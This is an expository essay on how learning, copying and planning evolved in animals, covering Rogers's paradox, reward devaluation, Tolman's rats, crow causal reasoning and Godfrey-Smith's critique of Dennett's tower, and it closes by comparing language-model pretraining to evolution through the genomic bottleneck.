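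At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning on this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well, while the unselected ones still showed no learning. Selection had made the flies learn faster and remember longer. It hadn't created the ability to learn from nothing, since unselected flies could reach similar scores with more training. The selected flies also did better on a quite different task, avoiding a smell that had come with violent shaking.

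That experiment fixed both s and r at values that favour learning. The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens varied them in experiments reported in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), where they observed that science had few hard facts about how learning evolves, despite all the research on how it works. They distinguished the fixity of the best action (how far it stays the same from one generation to the next) from the reliability of experience (how well a fly's own experience indicates the best action), which correspond roughly to s and r.

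Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes fly populations that evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of the two. The combination determined whether learning evolved, as the inequality suggests. Even reliable experience is of little use to a fly whose inherited preference is already right, and if that preference is often wrong, the fly gains nothing by learning from experience that is wrong just as often.

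The common claim that change favours learning is ambiguous, because the effect depends on when the change happens. Change between generations makes inherited responses worse, which helps learners, but change within a lifetime can make learned responses worse too. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, compared a range of models and found that their definitions of "change" differed markedly. The results of two models can therefore seem to conflict when the models describe different environments.

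In a second experiment, Dunlap varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever of the two had been reliable for their population. Rats have a similar bias. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, point out that rats easily link a sick stomach with an earlier taste but not with a light or a sound, and that in nature the taste is far more likely to be related to the illness. Natural selection can thus determine what an animal learns easily as well as whether it learns at all.

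Natural selection can also adjust how quickly an animal forgets. In Lotem and Halpern's example, each sighting of an object adds 1 unit to a memory, the memory loses 0.1 units a minute, and it becomes permanent at 4 units. An object that the animal sees every five minutes becomes permanent after about half an hour. One that it sees once an hour never does, because the memory of each sighting fades completely within ten minutes. These settings would suit a place where everything important turns up often and most rare events are accidents. In a place where some important things are rare, the same animal would forget them.

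Kawecki's flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives than unselected flies, by 15% for females and 10% for males. Their larvae also did badly when food was scarce. In competition with a standard strain, they made up only about 55% of the survivors, compared with about 80% for larvae from the unselected populations. Flies bred to survive on poor food, in turn, became worse at learning. Trade-offs like these probably explain why wild flies haven't evolved much better learning, even though they could do so in a year or two.

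### Rogers's paradox

An animal that copies can get the benefit of learning without the risk and effort of trial and error, for example by eating food that another animal has already tried. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copying can spread for this reason and still leave the population no better off than before.

Rogers, an anthropologist, imagined a species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves and pay c. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest version costs nothing. In each generation the environment changes with probability u, and a change makes the old behaviour wrong. (Rogers's environment has two states, and a disturbance leaves either one equally likely, so an outdated behaviour is worth no more than a guess. The algebra comes out the same.)

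Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier has the right behaviour. For that to happen, the animal it copied must have been right. A learner, which the copier meets with probability 1 − p, was certainly right. Another copier, which it meets with probability p, was right with probability q. The environment must also have stayed the same since then, which has probability 1 − u. Once the population has settled down and q no longer changes between generations,

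q = (1 − u)(1 − p + pq)

and solving this for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

Learners earn b − c whatever the others do. Copiers earn bq, which falls as copying spreads, because fewer animals are checking the environment and the average copied behaviour gets older. With b = 1, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Share of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
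|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Copying spreads for as long as copiers earn more than learners. It stops when bq = b − c, or q = 1 − c/b, which is 0.7 here. Putting that into the formula for q gives the share of copiers at which the population settles:

p = (c/b − u) / ((1 − u) · c/b)

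For these numbers p is about 0.74. By the same formula, copying can get started only if c/b > u. That is, what an individual loses by learning, as a share of the benefit, must be greater than the chance that a behaviour goes out of date in one generation. Dangerous trials should therefore favour copying. In the simulations of *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, populations that began with no copying evolved it when trials were dangerous. If the environment also changed, the agents that did best both watched others and learned from their parents.

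When copying stops spreading, the snerdwumps earn 0.7 on average, the same as if none of them copied. If they all learn, every animal has the right behaviour but loses 0.3 by learning it. With 74% copying, far fewer animals take that loss, but only 78% of the population has the right behaviour, and the two effects cancel out. The average peaked earlier, at about 0.76, when just under half the animals copied. But a copier still earned more than a learner at that point, so selection kept increasing the share of copiers.

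Rogers's result doesn't depend much on the exact formula for q. It holds whenever copiers have higher fitness than learners when copiers are rare and lower fitness when they are common, because the population settles where the two have equal fitness and a learner's fitness never changes.

Natural selection favours whatever does better than its rivals at the moment, so a new layer can spread without making the population as a whole any better at coping with its environment. The paradox therefore undermines a natural reading of Dennett's tower, in which each new floor improves on the one below. Dennett's Gregorian creature benefits from other people's failures with little effort or risk of its own, but in Rogers's model this is true only while enough others still do the work of finding things out.

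### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers accepted that human culture is useful. People have settled in places where no other ape could survive, using techniques they learned from each other. He concluded that his model must lack some feature that explains this, and named four candidates. Real copiers may prefer successful individuals, prefer behaviours that work, improve what they copy, or decide whether to copy based on how good the available information is.

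An animal can, for example, copy first and learn for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed this strategy as a solution to the paradox. With the numbers above, a single animal of this kind among the settled snerdwumps would copy correctly 70% of the time and lose 0.3 to learning the other 30%. It would earn 0.91, minus any loss from having to notice that a copied behaviour has failed. If the whole population adopts the strategy, copies fail only when the environment has just changed, and the average rises to 0.97, again before subtracting any loss from noticing failures.

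Copying with a check stops being worthwhile for the settled snerdwumps if the penalty for checking exceeds 0.21. An animal can check a copied fishing spot in an afternoon, but checking a copied taste for berries could kill it, and in that case copying with a check is no safer than plain trial and error.

In Rogers's model a copied behaviour can only go out of date. Suppose instead that every animal copies a technique and improves it by one step, and that in each generation there is a probability u that the environment changes and makes all the accumulated steps useless. The average number of steps, E, then satisfies E = 1 + (1 − u)E, so E = 1/u. With u = 0.1 the average technique is ten steps long, while an animal that learns alone never gets past the first step. This assumes perfect copying, but it shows how culture can carry gains between generations that no individual could make in one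 lifetime.

In Rogers's model, copying spreads only because it takes less effort than learning. A computer tournament described in *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) showed that copying can be useful even without that advantage. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for simulated agents with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour, watch what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned a payoff, and agents that earned more left more offspring.

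Strategies that relied heavily on copying did remarkably well, even when learning for oneself took no more time than copying. Existing theory had mostly predicted that a mixture of the two would win. Copying worked because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. An agent that knew behaviours worth 2, 5 and 9 would normally use the one worth 9, so an observer would copy that one, whereas a fresh trial would turn up a good or a bad behaviour at random. The observer didn't need to judge the behaviours, since the other agents had already selected them by acting in their own interest. The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information.

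This is close to the second feature missing from Rogers's model, a bias towards behaviours that work. That bias requires individuals to know several behaviours and be able to tell which is best, but a snerdwump knows only one.

### Slow knowledge and fast knowledge

These models suggest that the best way to acquire knowledge depends on how long it stays true. Knowledge that stays true for a very long time belongs in the genes, so that nobody has to acquire it again. Knowledge that lasts for some generations is worth copying, and knowledge that goes out of date within a generation or so is worth learning afresh. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* predicted no learning in a constant environment, individual learning in one that changed fast, and copying in between, alone or mixed with individual learning. Its simulations of small evolving neural networks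 largely matched these predictions.

*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* reports a related simulation in which the speed and size of environmental changes did not affect how much the agents learned, provided that learning evolved at all. The rate of change may therefore matter more for whether an animal learns than for how much it learns.

Copying does well only when the environment changes neither too quickly nor too slowly. Rogers calculated that for 90% of a population to copy and their behaviour still to match the environment closely (a correlation of 0.9), the environment would have to stay the same for 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. But if the environment is stable enough, selection favours a fixed inherited response over any kind of learning.

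A baby's reluctance to crawl over a drop fits the slow end of this scheme, because falling has always been dangerous. Language models have a version of this trade-off between what training stores in the weights and what the model picks up from its input. Rogers offered two examples from human societies, but warned that his model was far too simple to describe real culture. The Aché, a foraging people of eastern Paraguay, choose which plants and animals to go after much as a simple evolutionary model predicts, even though that model ignores tradition. The available food there may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide. Hunting techniques are much easier to copy than to discover and don't quickly become obsolete, so he expected people to learn them mainly from each other.

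## How are the four kinds told apart in animals, and do they form a ladder?

Finding out which animals learn or plan takes experiments, because ordinary behaviour is often ambiguous. A rat that runs straight to the food in a familiar maze may be repeating turns that led to food before, or it may know where the turns lead. The two look the same until something changes, so experimenters change something that would matter to a planner and watch what the animal does before it can learn from the results.

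Similar experiments distinguish the simpler kinds of learning. Pigeons peck at a light that comes on just before food arrives, and many go on pecking even when each peck cancels the food. Reward can't explain that, so the pecking, which looks like a rewarded habit, is probably classical conditioning, like the response of Pavlov's dogs to the bell.

### Spoiling the reward

The standard test for planning is reward devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats them. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

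A model-free learner and a planner value the lever differently:

model-free: value of pressing = running average of what pressing has earned

model-based: value of pressing = chance that pressing brings food × present value of the food

If pressing has brought food 80% of the time and the food was worth 1, a planning rat and a model-free rat both value pressing at 0.8. Once the food is worthless, the planning rat's value falls to 0.8 × 0 = 0, so it stops pressing. The model-free rat keeps pressing because its value stays at 0.8, as it hasn't pressed since the food lost its worth.

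The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because if spoiled pellets still arrived, a model-free rat would also find pressing unrewarding and gradually give up. Experimenters also need to know that the food lost its value. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour with 15 grams of one of their two training foods, then ten minutes in which they could perform the action for either food. Afterwards they had free access to both foods so that the experimenters could measure what they still wanted.

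Rats usually pass this test after moderate training and fail it after extensive training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls this result seminal for telling habits from goal-directed behaviour. Mice with limited training also pass. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, they pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one.

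With training, the same rat shifts from choosing by consequences to choosing by habit. This fits poorly with Dennett's tower, which puts the two abilities in the opposite order. "Skinnerian" and "Popperian" therefore seem to describe ways of choosing an action rather than kinds of animal.

Passing the test shows that the rat connects the lever with a particular food and takes account of what that food is worth now. A general drop in activity after eating wouldn't explain why the rat cuts back more on the action for the spoiled food than on the action for the other one. It is harder to rule out that the lever merely brings the food to mind and the thought of it puts the rat off. The test also doesn't require the rat to compare several possible actions, as a Popperian creature does.

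Failing the test is also ambiguous, especially in people. Tricomi and colleagues had people eat a snack until they were tired of it. Those with three days of training kept pressing a key for that snack, while those with one day of training pressed less. Three later studies did not find this effect of training. In two of them, most participants kept pressing even with little training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

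Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a simpler reason. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings during the test, so they might still have wanted the food for later, or pressed because they were bored. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one of the two rewards by making it cause a loss. Among 107 students, the amount of training again made no difference, but this time most stopped responding for the devalued reward. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. An animal or person that keeps responding in a devaluation test may therefore be pursuing something it still wants.

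There is also evidence that rats don't always begin as planners. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a form of learning by reward that is insensitive to devaluation from the start, so the usual sequence from planning to habit apparently has exceptions.

### Tolman's mazes

The American psychologist Edward Tolman was looking for planning in rats decades before the devaluation test. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and a second never did. A third group found none for the first ten days and food from the eleventh day. After food appeared, this group's errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the rats that had been finding food all along.

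This is latent learning. The late-fed rats had learned the maze without food and used what they knew once food appeared. A model-free learner that learned only from food would have had nothing to learn from until the eleventh day, and should then have improved as slowly as the others had at first. Critics replied that the early runs weren't entirely unrewarded, since rats may enjoy exploring and the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end. The unfed rats did improve a little before any food appeared. But such small rewards don't easily explain a sudden drop in errors when food arrived.

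Tolman also tested whether rats could take shortcuts. In an experiment published in 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened 18 others that fanned out. The most popular path, taken by about a third of the rats, pointed almost straight at where the food had been. Tolman thought that rats carried a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. But a lamp stood near the food, and the rats could have headed for the light without any map.

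Anyone who claims that an animal has a map needs to rule out simpler methods like this one. Godfrey-Smith lists three: following chemical cues, heading for one landmark near the destination, and path integration, in which the animal keeps track of its turns and the distances it travels. Honeybees can get home after several disruptions that should make these methods fail. Octopuses often come back to their dens from a different direction than the one they left in, even in turbulent water, but nobody knows how they do it.

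Planning also requires more than a map. An animal could know where everything is without using that knowledge to compare routes.

### Planning one choice at a time

A devaluation experiment usually tests an animal only once or twice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that can reveal planning from trial to trial. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On every trial they first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B did the opposite. Each screen offered two further options with different chances of winning money, and these chances drifted slowly so that people had to keep learning.

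The revealing trials are the ones with an unusual transition. Suppose that someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner gives the credit to A and chooses it again. A planner gives the credit to the option on the blue screen, and B is the better way of getting back there. If the win raises the value of the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 and the green screen stays at 0.5, then

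value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to B after winning with A. The full pattern is:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Repeats the symbol | Repeats the symbol |
| Usual screen, lost | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual screen, won | Repeats the symbol | Tends to switch |
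| Unusual screen, lost | Tends to switch | Repeats the symbol |

A mixture of the two methods fitted people's choices best, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones, though individuals varied a good deal. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues also found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both kinds of value, in roughly the same proportions as each person's choices. This was surprising because earlier work had linked that activity to model-free learning. Habit and planning may be less separate in the brain than they are in the two formulas.

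Each half of the pattern has a rival explanation. For the model-free half, *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests that people may store two choices as a single unit and repeat both after a win. They would then seem ignorant of the transitions even if they understood them. Someone could also appear to plan by learning a rule such as "after winning on blue, choose B" and applying it without thinking ahead. Long practice with a fixed structure makes such rules easier to learn, which matters most for animals because they may need months of training to do the task at all.

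A low score for planning doesn't show that someone can't plan, either. According to the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning doesn't improve accuracy on this task, so a person can skip the effort without losing accuracy.

### Rats at a fork

Rats often stop at a fork in a maze and look one way and then the other. Psychologists in the 1930s named this vicarious trial and error because they guessed that the rat was trying out the paths in its head. Researchers could later test this guess by recording from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many cells there fire mainly when the rat is in one place, so a program can estimate the rat's position from which cells are active.

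In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish applied this method to rats that had paused at a choice point. For a fraction of a second, the cells' activity matched places the rat hadn't reached yet. The decoded position moved ahead down one path, came back and then moved down the other.

This is the closest thing to a direct view of candidate actions inside an animal. It shows that the rat's brain represents the paths ahead one after another, but not that the rat evaluates them or that the sequences affect its choice. The sequences could be a by-product of memory.

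Later, Van der Meer and Redish found that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also became active at choice points, before the rat had received anything, as expected if it were judging the paths. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody trained rats on a version of the two-step task and found that temporarily silencing the hippocampus reduced planning. This is evidence that the hippocampus contributes causally to planning, but not specifically that the sequences at the fork do. But Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that the hippocampus can switch between representing two possible paths about eight times a second in rats that are running without a pause. Deliberation at the fork may therefore be only one use of a much more general process.

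### Where the ladder holds

The four kinds form a ladder only if every animal with a higher ability also has the lower ones. Godfrey-Smith checked this against a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng.

Almost every major group of animals with a left and a right side can learn by classical conditioning. Even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can do it. The few gaps include millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. There is also one report of classical conditioning in a sea anemone, whose ancestors separated from ours perhaps 650 to 700 million years ago.

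Learning by reward is patchier. Bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs can do it. The review has no reports of it in worms, spiders or wasps, although spiders and wasps can learn by classical conditioning. Missing reports are weak evidence that an animal can't learn this way, because experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli or not published their failures. But the worm *C. elegans* is one of the most intensively studied animals, so the lack of reports for it is somewhat stronger evidence.

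If the gaps are real, every animal that learns by reward can also learn by classical conditioning, and many animals have only the latter. The kinds would then form a ladder, with a rung that Dennett left out. Godfrey-Smith calls animals on this rung Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume, who described how ideas that occur together come to prompt one another. Simple conditioning doesn't work by trial and error, so natural selection seems to have produced a different kind of learning before it produced a second layer of generate and test. Learning by reward probably evolved several times, since its distribution among animals is scattered.

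Above learning by reward, Godfrey-Smith finds no single next step. Animals have gone in at least four directions, and planning may draw on any of them:

| Ability | What it adds | Evidence in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Rules such as "choose the larger one" | Clearest among invertebrates in bees |
| Causal reasoning | Producing an effect after only seeing it happen | Clear in young children, disputed in crows and rats |
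| Imitation | Using what others have found by trial and error | Tortoises and stingrays, more doubtfully octopuses |
| Mapping | New routes through known places | Rats and honeybees, perhaps octopuses |

Bees can learn an abstract rule with a brain of about a cubic millimetre. After learning to pick the larger of two objects, they can apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller object is closer in size to the one previously rewarded. A bee that had only memorised the rewarded size would pick the smaller object.

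Godfrey-Smith tentatively suggests that bees can map, abstract and copy to some extent but lack a rich notion of cause, while octopuses may map and copy but have little use for abstraction. If this is right, neither animal can be ranked above the other on a single ladder. He accepts that a single innovation might underlie several of these abilities, which would restore part of the ladder.

### Crows, toddlers and a block

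Causal reasoning has the clearest test. Suppose the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations can expect fruit the next time it is windy. An animal that learns by reward can learn to shake the branch if it first does so by chance and fruit falls. Only an animal that understands that the shaking causes the fruit to fall would shake the branch itself after seeing the wind do it once.

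Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, built a version of this problem for New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild, and for children within two weeks of their second birthday. A block dropped through one of six holes in a clear box would land on a platform and tip out a reward, meat for the crows and a marble for the children. Dropping the block through any other hole did nothing.

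On some trials the block lay on a ledge inside the box with a reward attached. When the crow or child pulled at the reward, they accidentally knocked the block onto the platform, and a second reward fell out. On the other trials the block lay on the ground in front of the box, and the solution was to pick it up and put it through the right hole, which nobody had shown them how to do.

None of the five crows managed it in 100 attempts each, even after seeing the block work 100 times. Reward soon taught them to push the block when it was on the ledge, and they eventually ignored it when it was on the ground. Sixteen of the 22 children succeeded. One solved the problem before seeing the block work, and the other 15 needed about six trials on average, half of them accidental demonstrations. Three other crows learned to lift the block and drop it in after about 112 trials in which the experimenters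 rewarded each small step, so the movements weren't too difficult for crows.

Two-year-olds also have a lot of practice with toys in which blocks go through holes, which could explain some of their success. The child who solved the problem at once can't have inferred the solution from the box's behaviour. The researchers analysed the attempts of 14 successful children in detail, and five of them tried a wrong hole first. But the other nine used only the right hole, whereas if the children had chosen holes at random, only two or three of the 14 would have started with the right one.

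The conclusion about crows is less secure. *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* called it premature, citing problems with the method and the theory. In an earlier experiment, crows that had pushed a platform with their beaks went on to drop stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues argue that those crows had taken part in the contact, not merely watched it. The stone-dropping may also involve little understanding. *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* found that crows ignored whether an object was heavy enough to work. A crow might be using the stone to extend its reach and letting go when the stone proves too short.

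The crows have done better in other experiments. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, four of eight birds spontaneously joined short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food, and one bird made tools of three and four pieces. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, reviews two decades of such results. Early tests suggested that the species couldn't mentally simulate a problem with string, but Taylor considers a 2019 study clear evidence that crows plan solutions to other tool problems by simulation. He warns that performance can change dramatically with the type of task.

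If crows can plan with tools but can't turn an observed cause into an action, then planning doesn't depend on that kind of causal reasoning. This would count against Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that a truly internal test of possible actions may require such reasoning. One failed task isn't enough to settle this.

Findings in rats are also disputed. In 2006, Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. The rats looked for food when they heard the tone, but less when their own lever press had caused it, as if they realised there had been no light. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that differences in how noticeable the stimuli were could explain such findings.

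### Copying in solitary animals

Simple forms of social learning are far more common than Dennett's tower suggests. He puts social learning at the top, with the Gregorian creatures, but even some animals that hardly have a social life do it. Red-footed tortoises live mostly alone, yet in a 2010 experiment they learned to walk around a fence to reach food after watching a trained tortoise do so, while tortoises that had seen no demonstration failed. Freshwater stingrays that had watched others get food out of a tube learned to do it in fewer trials and used the most efficient technique from the beginning.

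The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so Godfrey-Smith thinks that imitation almost certainly evolved several times. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes, by contrast, argues that if a solitary tortoise can learn by watching another tortoise, it probably does so through ordinary associative learning rather than a special mechanism for learning from others. The tortoise may have learned only that the end of the fence is worth approaching. On this account, copying is not a separate layer but a use of ordinary learning, perhaps helped by a tendency to pay attention to other animals.

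Neither view supports placing social learning above planning. An animal can benefit from others' trials without being able to plan, as the copiers in Rogers's model did.

### How much does a Popperian creature have to do?

Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to filter the actions it tries. By that standard, fish and many other animals qualify. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would then be enough. A fish that avoids a smell because a predator once appeared soon after it has filtered its behaviour without first testing any action. He thinks Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy", because planning is a form of generate and test only if the animal assesses consequences internally. By this higher standard, people are Popperian, and some mammals and birds may be.

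The objection is a good one, because without an internal test the third floor isn't another case of trial and error, the process that is supposed to unite the tower. It seems reasonable to say that rats meet the stricter definition. Devaluation experiments show that they take an action's consequences into account when they choose, and the recordings at the fork suggest that they consider more than one action.

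Dennett's *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) describes all four creatures as deliberate caricatures. Real animals, he writes, include intermediates between those that blindly try things and those that form hypotheses. A rudimentary Popperian creature might rank its options by an immediate feeling, so that some have a bad "smell" before it has tried them. One-trial taste aversion, as in the rats that avoided a food after a single bout of sickness, would be an extreme case on a continuum from lessons that are hard to learn to lessons that are easy. Dennett says that such a rat has an improvement with a Popperian rationale, but that experimenters can easily trick it because it has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

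In his account, people use the same substitute. A scientist may dismiss a hypothesis because it reminds them of something disreputable, without working out what would follow from it.

If the boundaries are gradual, the tower is more plausible but harder to test, because no single experiment can show which side of a boundary an animal belongs on. Researchers can still measure separately whether an animal predicts an outcome, uses the outcome's current value, and compares alternatives. In his reply, Dennett gives up sharp boundaries but keeps the order of the levels, which the branching evidence calls into question.

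### Sorting by brain architecture

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose that we stop ranking animals by what they can do. They argue that accounts like Dennett's face a dilemma. If a new ability was useful when it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it was useful only because of what it later made possible, its origin is unexplained, because natural selection can't favor an ability for its future benefits.

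Their alternative is to look at how information moves through the nervous system. They distinguish five arrangements:

| Architecture | Example | How information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Locally, through a diffuse net of nerves |
| Centralised | Flatworm | From the senses through a brain to the body, mostly in one direction |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that results feed back into earlier stages |
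| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Through several looping systems that work in parallel and interact |
| Reflective | Humans | Through systems that can represent and change their own flow of information |

Each change could have been useful immediately by doing an existing job with fewer resources. A network without loops needs ten layers of neurons for ten steps of processing, whereas a network with a loop can use one layer ten times, which saves tissue and energy. A loop also keeps information active after the stimulus has gone, which makes it possible to link events separated in time. The new abilities came later and needn't explain why the loops evolved.

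Planning develops across several of these stages. Insects can predict the consequences of their actions in elementary ways, and vertebrates can do so in more detail and over longer periods. Barron and colleagues describe their transitions as "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each transition depends on the earlier ones but may not leave an animal better off. For example, simple nervous systems withstand damage better, and recurrent networks are harder to train.

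Like Rogers's model, the scheme gives no reason to assume that each new layer is an improvement. It is speculative as a history, since brains don't fossilise, and aims only to show how such changes could have come about. It also explains less about the differences the tower was meant to capture, since a rat has the same laminated brain whether it is planning or acting from habit. Dennett could also accept the first half of the dilemma, because he needs each new way of learning to be useful but not to be a major transition in any special sense.

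### Learning mechanisms that people learn

Both Godfrey-Smith and Barron's team disagree with Dennett about the order of the abilities, but they explain the learning mechanisms mainly by biological evolution. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that culture produced some of these mechanisms. Most theories of culture treat it as a source of skills and beliefs. Heyes thinks it also supplies some of the mechanisms the mind uses to acquire and process them, and counts imitation, language and the ability to understand other people's thoughts among these "gadgets".

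Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until recently, so natural selection has had little opportunity to produce a mechanism for it. Yet learning to read changes the brain so that part of the visual system responds specially to written words. Children acquire this mechanism from other people and can then use it to learn from people who died centuries ago.

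More boldly, Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate. They can't see their own faces, so they need some way to link the sight of another person's smile to the muscle movements that produce one. One view is that such links are inborn, but Heyes thinks babies learn them one by one, for example when adults copy their expressions or when they see themselves in a mirror. A study of 106 infants published in 2016 found no reliable imitation of any of 11 gestures in the first weeks of life, which fits her view, though defenders of newborn imitation dispute its methods. Adults can also weaken or even reverse their automatic tendency to copy a movement by practising a different one in response, as one would expect if experience had formed the links.

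Language is the hardest case for her. Deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in schools from the late 1970s, developed a sign language far richer than the gestures they had arrived with. This suggests that children bring more to language than a general ability to learn, although they did need one another to develop it.

On Heyes's account, genes give humans friendlier temperaments, a strong interest in faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory, and culture builds the specialised mechanisms from these. Dennett could agree with part of this, because the Gregorian creatures in his tower get their thinking tools from culture. But if Heyes is right about imitation, people learn from one another partly through a mechanism they acquired by earlier social learning. A child's ability to copy then depends on how other people have treated the child, as well as on the lower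 layers that natural selection built.

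## Is pretraining more like evolution, like learning or like culture?

A language model begins pretraining with random weights, without the inherited brain, experience of the world or habit of watching faces that a child already has when learning from other people. Almost everything the model can do after pretraining comes from adjusting those weights to predict human text. Pretraining seems to correspond to evolution because it comes first and supplies what the later stages build on. But it corrects a single network's errors, one batch of examples after another, which looks more like learning, and the text itself is a product of culture.

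### A crude substitute for evolution

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made a well-known case for comparing pretraining to evolution. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he described a newborn zebra, which can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. A zebra wouldn't learn to do this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random and repeating whatever worked, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill in advance. Karpathy thought that much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

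An artificial network with billions of weights needs a starting point too. Nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide one, but predicting the many documents on the internet produces a network that can already do something. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" and described it as one solution to the cold start problem, which is that reward can't improve a learner that never does anything worth rewarding.

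He had run into this problem himself at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before there were language models to build it on. Without a language model, such an agent presses keys at random and almost never reaches a reward. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row and each step offers 20 options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. One that picks the right option half the time succeeds about once in a thousand, which gives it some successes for reward to strengthen.

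Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is convincing as a claim about the role pretraining plays. He didn't claim that the two work the same way, and he compared language models to ghosts rather than animals because they come from imitating human documents. Pretraining also differs from evolution in that gradient descent isn't a selective process.

### How much fits in a genome

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Karpathy later that month, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), and questioned whether pretraining and evolution even play similar roles. He suggested that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. A model's weights are the trained network itself, and a company can copy them whole, but an animal has to grow its brain from the DNA in an egg and a sperm.

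The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes

(Patel said three gigabytes, which is the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each letter.) A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), so it takes 37 bits to name the neuron at the other end of a connection. With a round figure of 100 trillion connections, the list would need

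100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 460,000 gigabytes

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, even without the strength of each connection, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of a million or more. By comparison, the language model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is nearly 190 times as much data as a human genome contains.

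The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In a brain of 1,000 neurons, a full list has to cover a million possible connections from one neuron to another. If the neurons come in 20 types, a rule that depends only on the types of the two neurons needs 400 entries, and the same 400 would be enough for a billion neurons of the same 20 types.

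Such rules can encode a surprising amount. A spider can build a web and a monkey fears snakes soon after birth. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues study such innate abilities in artificial networks. In models of this kind, a small "genomic" network computes the strength of every connection in a larger one, much as chemical labels guide growing nerve fibres to their partners. The larger network can then perform a task before any training of its own. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes networks built this way that did as well as directly trained ones on two tests of memory and logic, with far more compressible connections.

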